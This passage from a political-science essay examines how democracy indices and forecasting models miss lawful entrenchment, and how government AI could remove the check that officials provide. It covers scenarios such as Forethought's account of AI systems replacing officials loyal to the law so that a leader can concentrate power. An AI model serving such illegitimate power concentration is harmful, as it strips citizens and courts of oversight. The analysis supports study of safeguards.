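Orbán's defeat counts against the view that he had made himself impossible to remove, but it also exposes the weakness of incumbent losses as a measure. Little and Meng score each country by whether the incumbent lost its most recent election. Hungary's Socialist government lost in April 2010, so the measure correctly recorded a loss and Hungary looked healthy until 2014, even though Fidesz was damaging its democracy in those years by rewriting the constitution and the election law. Hungary then looked worse for twelve years. It has looked healthy again since April 2026, although Orbán's appointees were still in place after his defeat.

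V-Dem has classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, and its critics can reasonably cite Fidesz's landslide defeat as evidence against that classification. Autocrats do sometimes lose elections, but in Hern and Jacob's data a defeat was about 2.6 times as likely in a declining democracy as in an autocracy. Fidesz's victories in 2018 and 2022 support the classification, however, and by a rough calculation the three elections together favor calling Hungary a democracy by only about 1.3 to 1. That is too little to show that the experts were wrong, particularly because the rates depend on V-Dem's classifications.

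The size of the obstacle Magyar faced is better evidence of how entrenched Orbán was than the fact that Magyar overcame it. Tisza needed about ten points more of the list vote than Fidesz did in 2014 to win as many districts. Much of that gap arose because the opposition was divided in 2014, so it overstates the bias in the rules. Still, Scheppele told Gultasli that it was "something of a miracle" that Magyar broke through. Fidesz's advantage was serious, since it lasted for three elections before failing in the fourth, but critics who described it as permanent were wrong.

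The strongest evidence of entrenchment is what remained after the election. President Sulyok had three years left in office, and every law needed his signature. A change made the year before the election had removed parliament's only way to impeach him. Orbán's judges still filled the Constitutional Court, and almost fifty laws, some of them on ordinary social policy, could be changed only by a two-thirds vote.

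On July 18, five days after parliament passed it, Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his own term, Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reports. The obstacle was removed sooner than Scheppele had feared. Orbán responded that the last barrier had fallen, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarský prezident podpísal ústavný dodatok, ktorý ukončí jeho mandát* (2026). Orbán was right that a president who can block a government is a check on power, whoever appointed him, but he had arranged for this check to favor his own party after it lost.

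Tisza could remove it only because the party had 141 seats, eight more than a two-thirds majority requires. With nine fewer, Tisza would still have won the election and governed, and any dataset would have recorded the same defeat for the incumbent. But it could not have amended the constitution without Fidesz's votes, so Orbán's president and judges would have stayed, as would his laws that need a two-thirds majority to change.

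## What a late or missing signal does to forecasts

Aid agencies and researchers want to know which countries will become less democratic next, and the statistical models used to forecast this are trained mostly on democracy indices. If an index records a power grab late or never, the models trained on it will also be wrong, and the usual accuracy tests may not show the error.

### Building a forecast

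A forecaster first chooses a target event for the model to predict. An index usually defines this event, for example as a fall of a certain size or a move to a worse category. The forecaster then takes past country-years, such as Turkey in 2014, and notes whether the event followed each one within a year or two. The predictors describe the country before the event, and many often come from the same index. Fitting the model identifies combinations of predictors that preceded the event more often than usual. To test the model, the forecaster holds back some later years, uses the model to estimate probabilities for them, and compares these with what the index recorded.

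V-Dem's *V-Forecast* includes a model of this kind, called Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART). PART predicts year-to-year drops on V-Dem's four-step scale, which runs from liberal democracy through electoral democracy and electoral autocracy to closed autocracy. Most of its more than 400 predictors are V-Dem's own variables, and the rest cover GDP, population, ethnic groups' access to power, coups and armed conflict. The model averages the estimates of three machine learning methods. To test PART, V-Dem trained it on data from 1970 to 2009, used the 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then moved forward a year and trained it again.

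PART predicted drops well, even though they follow only about 4 percent of cases. Given one case that was followed by a drop and one that was not, it assigned the higher risk to the correct case 85 percent of the time. On a measure that penalizes false alarms more heavily, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.04 for a forecaster who knew only the 4 percent rate.

V-Dem says that the models are too complex to show easily which predictors matter most, but two simpler projects give some idea. *Data for Democracy* (Warode, Winkler and Wirth, 2022) predicted the same target from much the same data. Its three most important predictors were V-Dem's index of elected officials, the autonomy of the election commission, and whether lower-house elections had continued without interruption. This ranking comes from the weaker of its two models on the test years, so it is only a rough guide. *Forecast-Necessary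 Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova, 2026) forecast the EDI itself in 113 countries, and the predictors closest to it were civil society, the rule of law and well-established parties. Lawful entrenchment often targets these institutions, so a model should in principle be able to learn from it.

### Power grabs that count as non-events

ERT, V-Dem's dataset of episodes, leaves out any decline of less than 0.10 in the EDI. PART's target can miss declines for a different reason. A liberal democracy can drop to a lower regime category because the checks on its executive have weakened, but the line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy depends on elections and the freedoms around them. If the government of an electoral democracy takes over the courts, the country may stay in the same category, and the model will treat that year as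 one without a decline.

Suppose 1,000 country-years contain 30 real onsets of autocratization, 12 of them by lawful means, and the index misses 8 of those 12. It then records only 22 onsets, so a model calibrated to match the recorded frequency predicts an average risk of 2.2 percent instead of 3.0.

The missed cases are unlikely to be scattered at random, because lawful entrenchment mostly happens where elections and courts matter. If they were, every country's estimated risk would be about a quarter too low, but the harm would be limited because the countries would stay in the right order. A donor who wanted to help the ten most endangered would still pick the right ten. Suppose instead that all 12 lawful cases, and no others, fall in 200 country-years of one type, such as electoral democracies in which one party has a very large majority.

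| Type of country-year | Number | Real onsets | Real risk | Recorded onsets | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to lawful entrenchment | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 4 | 2.0% |
| All others | 800 | 18 | 2.25% | 18 | 2.25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 22 | 2.2% |

The model now rates the vulnerable group as slightly safer than the rest, although it is the group most at risk. The model will still look perfectly accurate when tested, because it is scored against the same index it learned from. If the next 1,000 country-years follow the same pattern, the model will predict 4 onsets in the vulnerable group and the index will record 4.

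A more accurate model would even appear worse than the misled one. Forecasters often score a model by the average squared gap between its probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Within the vulnerable group, a model that gave the true risk of 6 percent would score 0.0212 on the recorded onsets, and the misled model would score 0.0196. On the real onsets, the accurate model would score 0.0564 and the misled model 0.0580, but nobody could calculate those scores without a list of the real onsets.

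The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows how many cases the real indices miss. Specialists could estimate the number by rechecking years that an index recorded as quiet. In the example, 8 of the 978 years recorded as quiet are errors, so a random sample of 100 would on average contain fewer than one. A sample of 100 from the vulnerable group's 196 quiet years would contain about four. But the researchers would have to guess in advance which group was vulnerable, and the specialists might overlook the same things as the original experts.

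### Symptoms that look like early warnings

An index may also record the event years late. Suppose a government takes over the courts and broadcasters in 2011 and the index moves the country to a worse category in 2018, which is roughly what happened with Hungary. If a model forecasts two years ahead, its training data will label 2011 to 2015 as followed by no event within two years, and 2016 and 2017 as years just before an event. The model therefore learns to treat the same captured courts as harmless for the first five years after the takeover and as a warning sign only after that.

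A late downgrade can make a forecasting model look better than it is, because it isn't hard to predict in 2017 that an index will soon downgrade a country whose government took over the courts in 2011. Such a forecast can help an agency that allocates aid by index scores see which countries may soon lose eligibility, but it is of little use to voters or judges who want to stop the takeover. *Varieties of Forecasts*, the working paper behind PART, gives Hungary and Poland as examples of the transitions it tries to forecast, so the problem affects the very cases people want to predict.

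The same doubt applies to the predictors that Warode and colleagues found most important. When a government takes over the election commission, the commission's loss of autonomy may be a sign of trouble to come, but the takeover has already made the government harder to remove.

The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED) tries to separate precursors of erosion from symptoms, but the two can be hard to tell apart. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues 2024) lists manipulating the civil service as a precursor and a weakened civil service as a symptom. A coder could reasonably put the replacement of 2,000 tax officials under either.

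V-Dem's yearly recalculation of old scores also affects PART's test, which used the 2022 edition for all its V-Dem data. A forecaster at the end of 2010 would not have had the 2010 scores that PART used. A fairer test would use only the edition available at the time of each forecast. But that would leave fewer years to test, and because V-Dem counts drops in as few as 1.4 percent of countries in some years, the test would include few drops.

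### When no number moves

A model gives the same forecast whenever it gets the same inputs. Suppose two countries have identical values on all 400 predictors, and the model gives each a risk of 3 percent. If one government spends the year using tax audits against opposition donors and the experts do not notice, the model still gives both countries 3 percent. If the index score it is predicting does not change either, the forecast will later seem to have been right.

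A model with many predictors is less likely to miss a change that the index misses. PART, for example, can use V-Dem's question on whether officials get their jobs through connections, which is not part of any V-Dem index. If experts noticed a purge of the tax office, the model's inputs would then change even though the LDI did not. But the model gives a predictor weight only if past changes in it came before recorded events. If the index missed most of the earlier takeovers that began with appointments, the model will have learned to ignore appointments. Choosing a better target can correct this. But if the experts noticed nothing, only new measurements could help.

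### Lower thresholds and targets for checks and balances

The simplest remedy is to count smaller declines. In the example, suppose a lower threshold catches 5 of the 8 missed onsets but also flags 2 percent of the 970 years without an onset, because expert ratings vary by chance. That adds 19 false onsets. The index now records 46 onsets, 41 percent of them false, and the model's average predicted risk is 4.6 percent, further from the true 3.0 percent than before. A lower threshold also makes the experts' mood matter more. The effect of pessimism in Marquardt and colleagues' simulation is far below ERT's threshold, but it could account for much of a fall of 0.03 or 0.04.

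Another option is to define the target by something other than elections. V-Dem researchers have tried this with the Democratic Space Barometer, which Beger, Maxwell and Morgan describe in *2022-2023 Forecasts*. It forecasts six aspects of democracy separately, each with its own index and threshold. One is the power of parliament and the courts to hold the executive to account. Another is equality before the law and individual liberty, which is one of the three parts of the LCI. For each aspect, one model estimates the chance of a substantial decline within two years, and another estimates the chance of a substantial improvement.

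With a target like this, disabling parliament and the courts would count as an event even if the EDI did not change. The American decline of 2025 would very probably count, since legislative constraints fell furthest. The target would still be poor at detecting a takeover of the tax office, because impartial administration has little weight even in the index of equality before the law.

The Barometer also counts only changes from one year to the next. If the threshold were 0.05, an index could fall by 0.02 a year for ten years, losing 0.20 in total, without producing an event. ERT would catch a decline like that in the EDI because it adds up the yearly falls. Separate targets also mean more forecasts to interpret. Beger and colleagues note that a country sometimes gets a high probability of both a decline and an improvement in the same area, which they suggest may mean the country is at a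 crossroads. A target based on the courts will also sometimes count an honest judicial reform as a decline.

### Counting events

Researchers can also define targets by dated events instead of ratings. DEED had 5,979 events from 143 countries between 2000 and 2023. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that it counts a successful coup and a crackdown on one protest as one event each, that its coverage is uneven, and that a country whose democracy has long been poor may have many events without getting worse.

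V-Dem's score for Turkey fell sharply after 2012, while Little and Meng's index of observable facts stayed flat. The event dataset DEED recorded bursts of events in 2013, when the government repressed mass protests, and in 2016, after the failed coup. Baron and colleagues conclude from this case that observable indicators probably understated Turkey's decline. But DEED recorded very few Turkish events before 2013, a period that includes the 2010 referendum on the courts. The event counts rose more with the repression than with the earlier legal changes.

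News reports can make event data available sooner. *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*, by Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues, describes software that compares the meaning of headlines from more than 170 countries with sample headlines about coups, evasions of term limits and attacks on judges. People then check some of the results. The system also forecasts the risk of each type of event over the next twelve months. The researchers trained the detection model on news up to 2014 and tested it on news up to October 2025. According to the Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*, the model outperformed fixed-keyword searches, particularly for attacks on courts and evasions of term limits, which journalists describe in many ways.

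This is good evidence that software can record some lawful moves within months instead of years, but it does not show how many moves never reached a headline. A captured press may publish fewer headlines about the government's conduct, so the risk estimate could fall as the government becomes more entrenched.

Dates are clearest for outright breakdowns. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* makes monthly forecasts from over 2,000 dated regime changes, with coups and self-coups (in which a leader already in office seizes further power) as separate types. Forecasting dated events like these largely avoids the problem of late recording, but when leaders entrench themselves lawfully, the old regime rarely ends on a specific day.

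### Asking experts for probabilities

Forecasters can skip the index and ask people how likely particular events are, including specific steps toward entrenchment. In November 2024, Bright Line Watch asked political scientists whether Trump's appointees would use the FCC to challenge a broadcaster's license and whether his administration would fire tens of thousands of civil servants. The FCC's 2026 order to ABC's stations arguably fits the first question.

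Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* checks 69 earlier predictions of events that would be bad for American democracy. Experts gave the events an average probability of 45 percent, but only 22 percent happened. Individual forecasts had an average squared error of 0.20, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Giving every event a 22 percent chance would have scored 0.17, although nobody knew that rate in advance. The group's median forecast also scored 0.17, and correcting it for pessimism lowered the score to 0.10. The correction seems to be based on the same 69 events, so it will probably help less with new ones, but pooling and correcting expert forecasts still beats relying on a single expert.

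The U.S. Democracy Threat Index, which the forecasting site Metaculus runs with Bright Line Watch, lets anyone forecast such questions. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* defines its value as the average probability of 39 observable events over a two-year period. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* argues that probabilities are more informative than yes-or-no outcomes, since a rise from 10 to 50 percent in the chance of a canceled election is alarming even if the election goes ahead. It also points out that whoever picks the questions can bias the index. For example, one question on favors for donors mentions spending on cryptocurrency linked to the president, which so far suits Republicans more than Democrats. The scores for 2021 to 2024 are also weak evidence of a trend, because the organizers wrote the questions in 2025 and may have preferred new threats.

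Events can also be recorded late. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of 37 events for 2025–2026 had occurred by the summer of 2026. Metaculus forecasters had given a 7 percent chance to one of them, a senior military leader joining a campaign or taking a civilian executive post. A recently retired vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress in January, which two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, pointed out in July. They also cited past mergers that led Metaculus to annul another question whose criteria misdescribed how the government reviews mergers.

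Bright Line Watch also compared the Metaculus forecasts with the median forecast from three AI systems. The correlation was 0.88 for events in 2027–2028, which could not have happened yet, but only 0.30 for 2025–2026. Many of the gaps in the earlier period came from disagreement over whether an event that had already happened met the written criteria.

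## How AI could reduce the need for officials' cooperation

Almost every measure described so far needed officials to carry it out. Prosecutors drafted the charges against İmamoğlu, personnel offices sent the dismissal letters in Washington, and local officials in Bihar collected the forms used to decide who stayed on the voter roll. Any of them could have refused, worked slowly, talked to a reporter or resigned. If software did more of this work, a leader would depend on fewer people.

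### The check that officials provide

President Richard Nixon's staff kept an "enemies list" of his opponents and wanted the IRS to audit people on it. The leaders of the Treasury and the IRS declined, as Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts. Nixon could have fired them, since no law protected the treasury secretary or the IRS commissioner from dismissal. They believed they had their own duty to apply the law faithfully, and the IRS's strong tradition of independence supported them.

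Officials delay orders more often than they openly refuse them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that the real limit on presidents has always been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees, who may carry out an order slowly, misread it or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen."

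Officials also expose abuses. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists scandals that insiders revealed, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. American law protects officials who refuse to break the law, and those who go along with a crime risk prosecution under a later government.

An abuse is less likely to leak when fewer officials take part. If each participant independently has a 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent with 50 officials and 23 percent with 5. Leaders can also reduce the risk of a leak by choosing loyal people, which gives them a reason to make career staff easier to fire.

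The need for officials' cooperation is an unreliable check on leaders. Officials often obey orders they should question, and some obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. But no leader can abolish this check by signing a single document.

### The argument that AI weakens the check

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four expand what a president can do: emergency powers, automated law enforcement, mass persuasion and secret military systems. The fifth gives the president closer control over the rest of the executive branch.

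An AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could learn to predict the president's opinion on almost anything. Agencies would run every memo and draft rule through it. Even the most detail-minded presidents can follow only twenty or thirty issues closely, but the model could also predict their views on wetlands permits or the labeling of organic food. From time to time the president would check a sample of its answers and correct them. Rozenshtein points to a small precedent from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, asked federal employees to describe what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential.

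O'Keefe and colleagues also describe several effects on the other branches of government. AI agents have no conscience and no career to protect, so by default they will be built to obey. They will also keep secrets, which gives officials a reason to use them for the most controversial work. They can finish a task before a court has time to stop it. When an agent acts online, its victims may be unable to prove that the government was behind it.

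Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this need spreads power through society. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this need, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to one person. The report treats such replacement as especially dangerous in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. It also notes that governments often lack the staff to use some of their legal powers, and that cheap AI labor would let a leader use these powers selectively against opponents.

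Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They expect pressure to make government systems follow the law, but think a determined leader could overcome it. In one of their scenarios, a popular president demands that AI systems throughout the executive branch put presidential orders first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the AI systems replace them, so the resignations do not slow the president down.

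Their argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts, whereas Rozenshtein thinks the tools of 2025 were already good enough for his purposes. Both can be right, because screening memos for loyalty takes much less ability than replacing the people who write them. Either way, leaders would need fewer people, but they would still need some to train the model, connect it to government databases and keep it running, and any of them could leak. No government is known to have built a loyal AI workforce, so the argument is a forecast about what leaders will want and what their suppliers and courts will allow.

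### Prosecution, regulation and rule-writing

American courts rarely question a decision not to prosecute, partly because no office has the resources to pursue every offense. Software that searched all the records would remove that justification. Rozenshtein worries mainly about a government that would then enforce every law against everyone, which would be harsher than Congress intended because Congress set penalties expecting prosecutors to ignore minor cases. Such enforcement would at least be impartial, but a leader who wanted to entrench himself would use the software to find offenders and then choose which ones to prosecute.

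In the earlier example, 100 officials failed to declare gifts, and prosecutors charged 40 from the opposition and 2 from the government's side. If human investigators did the work, many of them would know which town halls they had been told to skip. If software found all 100 offenders in an afternoon, one political appointee could choose which 42 to charge. But the software would also have produced a list of the 58 who weren't charged, which is evidence that defendants usually lack. The appointee would still need lawyers to sign the charges, and in the United States a grand jury and a judge would have to accept them, as they refused to do in many of the cases against Trump's critics.

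Among regulators, AI would make the least difference where a few people already decide. The FCC's pressure on broadcasters needed little more than its chairman and a small staff. AI would matter much more in agencies that make thousands of similar decisions, such as those on tax audits, building permits and workplace inspections. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, describes a leader who wants to turn a regulator against opponents. In a traditional agency, many officers would have to interpret the rules selectively and justify their decisions consistently, and some would balk or leak. If the agency had already automated its reviews, the leader would need far fewer willing people, and the software could also write the justifications.

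Writing rules also takes expert labor. DOGE built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, according to *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. Proposals in Ohio, Virginia and the US Congress have similar aims. Software could usefully remove obsolete rules and tidy up the language, as people did by hand in Ireland, but Schneier and Sanders note that the American proposals are openly ideological. Cutting regulation does not by itself make a president harder to remove. The tool would matter more if a government used it to rewrite election, broadcasting or civil service rules faster than opponents could read them.

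### A model of what a successor inherits

Peterson models this concern mathematically. In the model, a well-meaning government automates part of its administration and then loses power to a leader who wants to remove the checks on the executive without breaking any rules. The model gives the probability that the new leader succeeds.

AI systems give uncertain answers, and officials cannot defend an uncertain answer in court. The first government therefore adds fixed criteria that turn each answer into either approval or a flag for further review. These criteria make decisions consistent and easy to check, but they also let people inside the government learn from experience what will pass. A leader can then search the many cases the law leaves unclear for actions that pass review and still weaken a court or an opposition party.

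In the simplest version of the model, the chance of finding at least one such course of action is:

p = 1 − exp(−(μ0 + η·x·s))

Here x is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and s is how standardized that review is, from 0 to 1. μ0 is the risk without any AI, and η is how easily the leader can exploit the automated part. The leader would find μ0 + η·x·s successful moves on average, and the formula converts this average into the chance of finding at least one.

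Peterson gives no values for μ0 or η, and nobody has measured them. Setting μ0 to 0.05 and η to 1, purely for illustration, gives these results:

| Share of decisions through AI review | Review loosely standardized (s = 0.3) | Review highly standardized (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 | 10% | 21% |
| x = 0.8 | 25% | 54% |

Without AI, the chance would be 5 percent. Expanding the use of AI and standardizing its review reinforce each other, because a trick that works in one office will work in every office that uses the same criteria. All the figures apply only once a hostile leader has taken office. If the chance of that were 10 percent, the 54 percent in the table would mean an overall risk of about 5 percent.

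Governments that expand automation also face pressure to standardize, because they have too few people to review the unclear cases. Suppose staff can review 5 percent of an agency's cases by hand and the software is unsure about 20 percent of the cases it handles. The agency can then send only a quarter of its cases through the software. To send 80 percent, it would have to adopt criteria that leave only about 6 percent of those cases unclear.

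### Why more auditing can lower the risk and then raise it

A hostile leader can also break the law and hope to get away with it. Better records and clearer rules make this harder, so reforms that make decisions easier to audit reduce this risk while increasing the other. The next table uses the same values for μ0 and η, with 80 percent of decisions going through AI review. It also assumes that open lawbreaking would succeed half the time with no standardization, and that this chance falls quickly as standardization increases, as in an example in Peterson's appendix.

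| Standardization (s) | Open lawbreaking succeeds | Procedurally clean route succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 25% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 41% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 54% | 54% |

The early reforms reduce risk because they expose blatant abuses. After that, little open lawbreaking is left to prevent, but each further step still makes the review more predictable to insiders. If only 20 percent of decisions went through AI review, the total risk would fall from 52 percent to about 17 percent and then rise only to 21 percent, so standardization would be well worth having.

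Peterson distinguishes records that help outsiders check a decision from uniform criteria that help insiders predict one. In the model, better records always reduce the risk, and more uniform criteria always increase it. Total risk starts to rise because governments usually buy the two together, not because of auditing alone.

Three safeguards reduce the risk without giving up the records:

- Limits on how many proposals political appointees can put through review, so that they have fewer chances to find one that passes.
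- A separation between the people who run the review and the people who carry out policy, so that appointees learn less from each result.
- Quick appeals and remedies, so that an abuse that passes review does not last long enough to matter.

In Peterson's appendix, the effects of these safeguards multiply. Strengthening any one of them enough to halve its part of the risk would cut the 54 percent in the example to between 32 and 34 percent, and doing so for all three would cut it to about 10 percent. But the safeguards need legislation, independent staff and money, while the savings from automation come quickly. Peterson also shows that a later democratic government might undo only part of an inherited system, because dismantling it costs more as it grows.

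The model helps show how these pieces fit together, but it cannot show that the danger is real, because Peterson assumes that standardization helps insiders. Clearer criteria might instead settle many unclear cases and leave a hostile leader less to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that if this effect were strong enough, the upturn could disappear. The model makes predictions that researchers could test. After a change of government, agencies with more automated and uniform reviews should approve more contested actions, and the effect should be weaker where AI only advises.

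### What governments do now

US federal agencies must list their AI uses every year. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). FedScoop reported that about 9 percent of all entries were already retired, so roughly four in ten had not yet reached the pilot stage.

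Agencies put 445 uses in the "high-impact" category, which covers AI that can influence decisions affecting a person legally or materially. Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* lists the Department of Veterans Affairs (215), the Justice Department (114) and Homeland Security (55) as the largest users. Some of these uses, such as software that summarizes veterans' medical records, have nothing to do with political power. The Justice Department's are more relevant. It listed 315 uses in all, and law enforcement accounted for 62 percent of those it had deployed, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

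The federal inventory of AI uses is least complete where abuse would matter most. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers AI inside purchased software but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies can leave out national security uses, and the Justice Department withheld some information. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that the entries are self-reported and uneven, and that they omit DOGE's efforts. High-impact systems are supposed to have safeguards such as independent review and a way to appeal. An unofficial tally, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, found that for each safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies had stated nothing, though the safeguards may still exist.

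DOGE's work better shows how a political team might use such tools. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had used AI to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The software read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked over 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. The department said that its staff reviewed the contracts before making decisions. The following month, the *Washington Post* reported that the housing department had used DOGE's deregulation tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks, and that an employee there had found mistakes in the tool's reading of the law.

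The State Department also planned to use AI to search the social media accounts of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas, Axios reported in March 2025. University professors sued over the government's wider campaign against noncitizen protesters, and that September a judge ruled that it violated the First Amendment. A senior immigration official had testified in the case that analysts worked through thousands of names, most of them from a pro-Israel website. A court can question an official about how he chose his targets, but it would learn much less from software that kept no record of its reasons.

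Australia's experience shows what a government can do with much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt compared people's benefit claims with their yearly income from tax records, assuming they had earned the same amount every two weeks. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year. If that person had claimed benefits while out of work, the system treated the income as undeclared and demanded money back. The person then had to prove otherwise. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people, and in 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

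Robodebt was not a power grab, and it is mixed evidence on whether automation weakens officials' ability to block a scheme. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that a bureaucracy working by hand would have collapsed under the complaints much earlier, whereas the automated system filtered them out. But officials were also in a position to stop the scheme, and it went ahead even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that its method would need a change in the law.

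*The Chancellor Trap* also concludes that automation can weaken a ruler. Whoever controls what the software reports and how it drafts decisions may end up with the real power, while the leader sees only what the system passes on. The opposition would gain little from this, because advisers or suppliers with hidden control would be no easier to vote out than a president.

### When advice becomes a decision

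The contract tool made recommendations, while Robodebt made decisions, and this difference affects how much officials can still act as a check. An official who has to approve each recommendation can still refuse it or leak it. But if the software's output takes effect unless someone steps in, only the people who designed or supervise the system can refuse.

Many uses fall in between. An official who must approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, and will accept nearly all of them. Rozenshtein warns that a legal requirement for human approval could become a rubber stamp in this way. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, cites a survey in which 44 percent of senior executives said AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, expects the most important government system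 to be an adviser to the president, and expects systems that copy the president's opinions throughout the agencies to matter less. A good adviser would make a president better informed, but the president would still need people, or other software, to carry out orders.

Staff cuts make it harder to keep people in charge. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department security official, said at a conference in October 2026 that having a person check AI's work had become "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted the software to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at the border agency disagreed and wanted to keep people involved. Rojas was talking about workload, and nothing suggests a political motive. But in Peterson's model, the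 motive of the government that automates doesn't matter, because the danger comes from whoever inherits the system.

### The case for a responsive administration

Supporters of presidential control can reply that nobody elected the officials who delay a president's orders, and that voters can remove the president. They make the same argument for easier firing, and Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* applies it to independent agencies. If that is right, software that faithfully applies the president's policies in every office should make government more democratic. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that helping a president carry out his program has benefits, and Rozenshtein expects AI to bring faster service and less bias.

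The reply is convincing for most government work, such as issuing building permits. As with the firing of regulators, it is much weaker for decisions that affect whether voters can remove the president. *Presidential Administration After Arthrex* (Rosenblum and Hills, 2026) argues that American law already has a basis for separating cases where a president may control officials to achieve policy goals from cases where the law may limit him to supervising them. A government could apply the same distinction to software, letting the president set the criteria for permits but preventing political appointees from changing how the tax agency selects people for audit.

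### Software that refuses, and software that keeps records

Developers could also build AI that refuses unlawful orders, an idea known as law-following AI. Unlike a human official, software would not obey an illegal order out of fear of losing its job. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution's instruction that Claude should refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. A commentary from the University of Oxford quotes a similar rule against helping anyone seize illegitimate control over society.

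A government that dislikes such refusals can change suppliers. After Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its software, according to Government Executive. A government can also run a model whose weights anyone can download, as DOGE did with Meta's Llama, and then the developer cannot cut off access.

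Lawful entrenchment is a harder problem, because AI that refuses only unlawful orders would still help carry it out. Each of the 42 prosecutions in the example is lawful. A rule against "illegitimate" concentrations of power covers more, but someone has to decide what is illegitimate, and elected governments will reasonably ask why that should be a company. Forethought proposes a narrower rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. It also suggests logging how people use these systems and reviewing the logs for patterns, since each request may look acceptable on its own.

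Records are the more promising protection against selective enforcement. An automated system can log every case it examined, including those it dropped, which human prosecutors seldom do. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that governments can use AI legitimately if they make their systems transparent and keep identifiable people responsible for the results. It also recommends testing in advance whether a hostile new government could quickly repurpose the system. That advice fits Peterson's model well.

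Logs help courts only if they exist and a judge can see them, and digital systems can just as easily keep no records. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could fund a presidential model only on condition that it preserves its prompts, outputs and logs, but a president could claim executive privilege over them. The *Armstrong* rule would also limit defendants' access to prosecutors' files. If the log of dropped cases counts as part of those files, defendants would be unable to get the best evidence of selective prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts and Congress should change the rules on selective prosecution for this reason, and whether designers could make government systems comply automatically with court orders.

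### Errors and remaining staff

Current systems also make mistakes. Schneier and Sanders wrote in September 2025 that DOGE had produced few successful examples of automation. The contract tool's errors were obvious to anyone who looked at the contracts, and a leader who used it to target opponents would have picked many of the wrong people. Agencies that use AI also need staff to maintain it, connect it to old databases and explain its decisions to judges, and those staff can still refuse to cooperate.

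This protection will probably shrink. Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said at the October 2026 conference that many tools had "improved dramatically over the last year". Mistakes are also less of an obstacle to a government that doesn't mind harming bystanders. An opposition donor still loses money and time to an audit that finds nothing. Robodebt ran for about four years even though its central calculation was wrong.

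## Which indicators would register AI control of the administration

Suppose such errors become rare, and an elected president needs only a few people to run the software. The president takes office in an established democracy in January, almost four years before the next national election. Government agencies already use AI to choose which tax returns to audit, which license applications to approve quickly, which benefit claims to check and which complaints to investigate. The president signs an order that puts the instructions for all these systems under a small office in the presidency. The order is within the president's legal powers, and its stated aims are to reduce fraud and make policy consistent.

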